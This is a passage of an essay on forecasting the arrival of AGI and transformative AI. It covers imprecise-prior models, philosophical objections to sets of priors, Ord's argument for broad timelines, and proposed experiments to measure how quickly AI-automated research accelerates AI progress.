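Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, therefore proposed a set of priors on the unknown chance itself. When there are two possible outcomes, the set contains every beta prior with the same strength, s, which is the total number of virtual successes and virtual failures. Before any data, the probability of success on the first trial ranges from 0 to 100%. After k successes in n trials, the limits are

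lowest = k/(n + s), highest = (k + s)/(n + s)

Lee works through an example of Walley's in the documentation for a statistics package. Six marbles are drawn from a bag, and one is red. With a strength of 2, the probability that the next is red lies between 12.5% and 37.5%.

Walley suggested a strength between 1 and 2. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists the strengths of the standard priors, which are 2 for Laplace's and 1 for Jeffreys's when there are two outcomes. With a strength of 2, after 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year ranges from 0 to 2/72, or 2.8%. The lower limit stays at 0 however many years pass without AGI, because the set includes priors that make AGI arbitrarily unlikely, and years without AGI are no evidence against those priors.

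The upper limit is more surprising, at 13% over five years, because Ord gives transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone, a chance of about 20% in that time. A model of near-ignorance thus rules out a fairly moderate forecast. Every prior in the set rests on two strong assumptions, a constant yearly chance and a strength of only 2.

With a strength of 2, two failures are enough to halve the upper limit. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, think the limit falls much too fast when an event has never occurred. In their example, an engineer expects 1.5% of the failures in a system with four backup components to involve three components at once. After 36 failures with no such case, a strength of 2 cuts the estimate to less than 0.1%.

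They recommend asking how many failures it would take to halve the highest probability one finds credible. A forecaster might put the yearly chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and want 100 years without AGI before halving the upper figure. The strength is then 100, and after 70 years without AGI the range for next year is 0.06% to 0.59%. The forecaster learns at a sensible pace and the lower limit stays above zero, but the method requires three opinions from the forecaster.

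Piatti and colleagues found that the range from Walley's model goes back to 0 to 100%, whatever the record, if there is any chance, however small, that people would record a year as a failure when AGI had arrived. This happens because the set includes priors under which AGI is almost certain every year, and under those priors 70 recorded failures can all be mistakes. With a single ordinary prior, such a small chance of error would hardly change the forecast. Such mistakes are plausible for AGI, since an article in Nature argued in February 2026 that existing AI already qualified.

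### Objections to sets of priors

Susanna Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to ranges from 0 to 100% partly because they sometimes prevent learning. A natural reply is to use narrower sets, but Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this gives up the main reason for having a set. If a forecaster adopts a set because the evidence does not single out one prior, the set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence, and for most questions such a set blocks learning. Leaving some priors out is a largely subjective choice, like choosing a single prior. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids the problem.

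Vallinder's argument seems right about near-ignorance, but it is a weaker objection to the set of 33%, 58% and 81%. Those three are a sample of what simple rules produce, and nobody chose them as the only priors compatible with the evidence. A planner can use them to check whether a decision depends on which rule is used.

A more practical objection is that requiring priors to agree can cause indecision. Suppose a funder considers two grants, one after the other. Grant A gains 15 if an explosion happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, and grant B does the reverse. A is worth making if the probability of an explosion is above 40%, and B if it is below 60%. If the priors range from 33% to 81%, they disagree about both grants, so a funder who needs agreement before acting may refuse both, even though making both would guarantee a gain of 5.

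In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets with these payoffs to argue that perfectly rational people have single probabilities rather than ranges. In Elga's view, any rule that lets people refuse both bets is too permissive. A stricter rule, such as always using the midpoint of the range, prevents them from refusing both but makes the range pointless, because they then act on a single number.

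In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) answer that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires in a sequence of choices. Others pointed out that some rules for choosing with a set of priors do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted the correction. In the grant example, a funder following the worst-case rule refuses each grant when considering them one at a time, but makes both when considering them together. A funder following the regret rule makes both either way. This suggests that anyone using a set of priors should judge whole plans instead of separate projects.

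A related argument, that sets of priors are an illusion because any action reveals a single probability, fails because an action shows only which side of a threshold the probability is on. A government that pays 50 to prevent a loss of 100 acts as if the chance of that loss were at least 50%. Pressing it for an exact number would produce one without a reason for it, which the philosopher Mark Kaplan called "false precision".

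Some people's choices also don't fit any single probability. Under the worst-case rule, a planner with a range of 33% to 81% would pay up to 81 to insure against a loss of 100 from an explosion. A planner with nothing at stake would pay only 33 for a ticket that pays 100 if an explosion happens, and only 19 for a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't, although the two tickets together are certain to pay 100. Supporters of single probabilities can fairly call this a defect of the rule.

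Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that almost everyone accepts some imprecision, since a friend who put the chance of rain at 0.50496847 would sound absurd. The remaining question is how wide the range should be, which matters because a wide enough range makes every action permissible. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, raises the possibility that we are clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future. This worry is weaker for a government deciding whether to monitor AI laboratories, because the thresholds for acting are often low and the costs are fairly well known.

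### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord applies similar reasoning to the date of transformative AI in *Broad timelines*. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He thinks nearly everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, and that well-known forecasters already do. Even Kokotajlo gives AI that matches top human experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. With these probabilities, a plan that fits only the most likely term would fail about two-thirds of the time.

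Ord warns governments against two mistakes. One is to feel free to pick whichever date is convenient because experts disagree, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which Ord thinks will probably not happen until it is too late for anything but crude responses.

For individuals, the main implication is that slow projects are often still worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A project with probability P of coming too late must be 1/(1 − P) times as good as one that has its effect immediately to have the same expected value. At 20%, that is only 1.25 times, and people's best option is often several times better than their next best. Ord guesses that someone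 whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

A community can cover more possibilities than one person can. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists may be going beyond hedging and betting on early arrival, and so doing less to train students, found organisations and build research fields. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the governments in power may all be different, so plans tailored to today's conditions may be useless. Tsvi similarly complains in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that efforts to reduce existential risk put too much weight on plans for AGI within ten years.

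Some people who accept a broad distribution still think most specialists should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. If it does, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more, and later work can do little to make up for what they missed. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and early arrival may be more dangerous. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later.

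A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and that work aimed at this case does three times as much good as work aimed at later arrival. Early arrival then accounts for

(0.2 × 3)/(0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

of the good at stake. If the chance is 50%, the share is 75%. Two people with the same broad distribution can therefore recommend quite different portfolios if they disagree about the factor of three, for which there is very little data.

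Another response is that if AI arrives early, research will have too little time to solve the problems, so the best hedge is to slow AI down. Critics also find Ord's milestone vague, since AI might be able to take over the world years before or after it doubles the rate of progress. Ord replies that with a precise milestone, such as AI automating 99% of remote jobs, planners would also need to forecast how it relates to the deadline they care about.

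The evidence since Ord wrote has mostly favoured earlier dates. A planner who now gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should require a five-year project to be twice as good as a quick one, instead of 1.25 times as good. This weakens the case for slow projects, but the best of them are still worth doing.

### Which measurements would help most

A measurement is most useful to a planner if it could move all the priors to the same side of a threshold. For a software intelligence explosion, the best candidate is probably a direct measurement of r with computing power held fixed. Existing estimates come from years in which computing power and the number of researchers grew together. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimates to correct for this, but by less than the factor of three that Ho and Whitfill propose. With the larger reduction, their log-uniform prior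 would have given acceleration a chance of about 21% instead of 58%.

A laboratory could give several groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same computing budget, and vary how much work each group does. If the software's efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort, r is above 1. The table shows the chance of an explosion given the result of such an experiment, assuming the result has a standard error of a factor of 1.3 and r lies between 0.4 and 3.6.

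| Measured r | Prior flat in r | Log-uniform | Flat in 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 81% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 94% | 90% |

Any result below about 0.93 or above 1.07 would put all three priors on the same side of a 50% threshold. But this depends on the precision of the measurement. If the standard error were a factor of 2, a measured r of 1.5 would leave a range from 50% to 87%.

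The real error would be larger than the statistical error. Agents working on a small problem can borrow ideas from published research, which makes r look too high. They also start with the easiest improvements, and a short experiment cannot show how quickly the returns will fall. Repeating the experiment at several scales would help, because the trend in r would give some idea of its value at the frontier.

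Tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research, as Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to do, would be more useful for deciding whether to start a five-year project, because that decision depends on the chance of early arrival. Nobody has proposed a comparable experiment for the ceiling on software efficiency, so planners will probably have to keep a wide range for it.

Experiments that measure r by having AI agents improve AI software also produce better AI software, so they may bring forward the explosion they are meant to predict. Laboratories that already use agents for this work could reduce this risk by recording effort, computing power and results in their existing projects and sharing the figures with outside forecasters.
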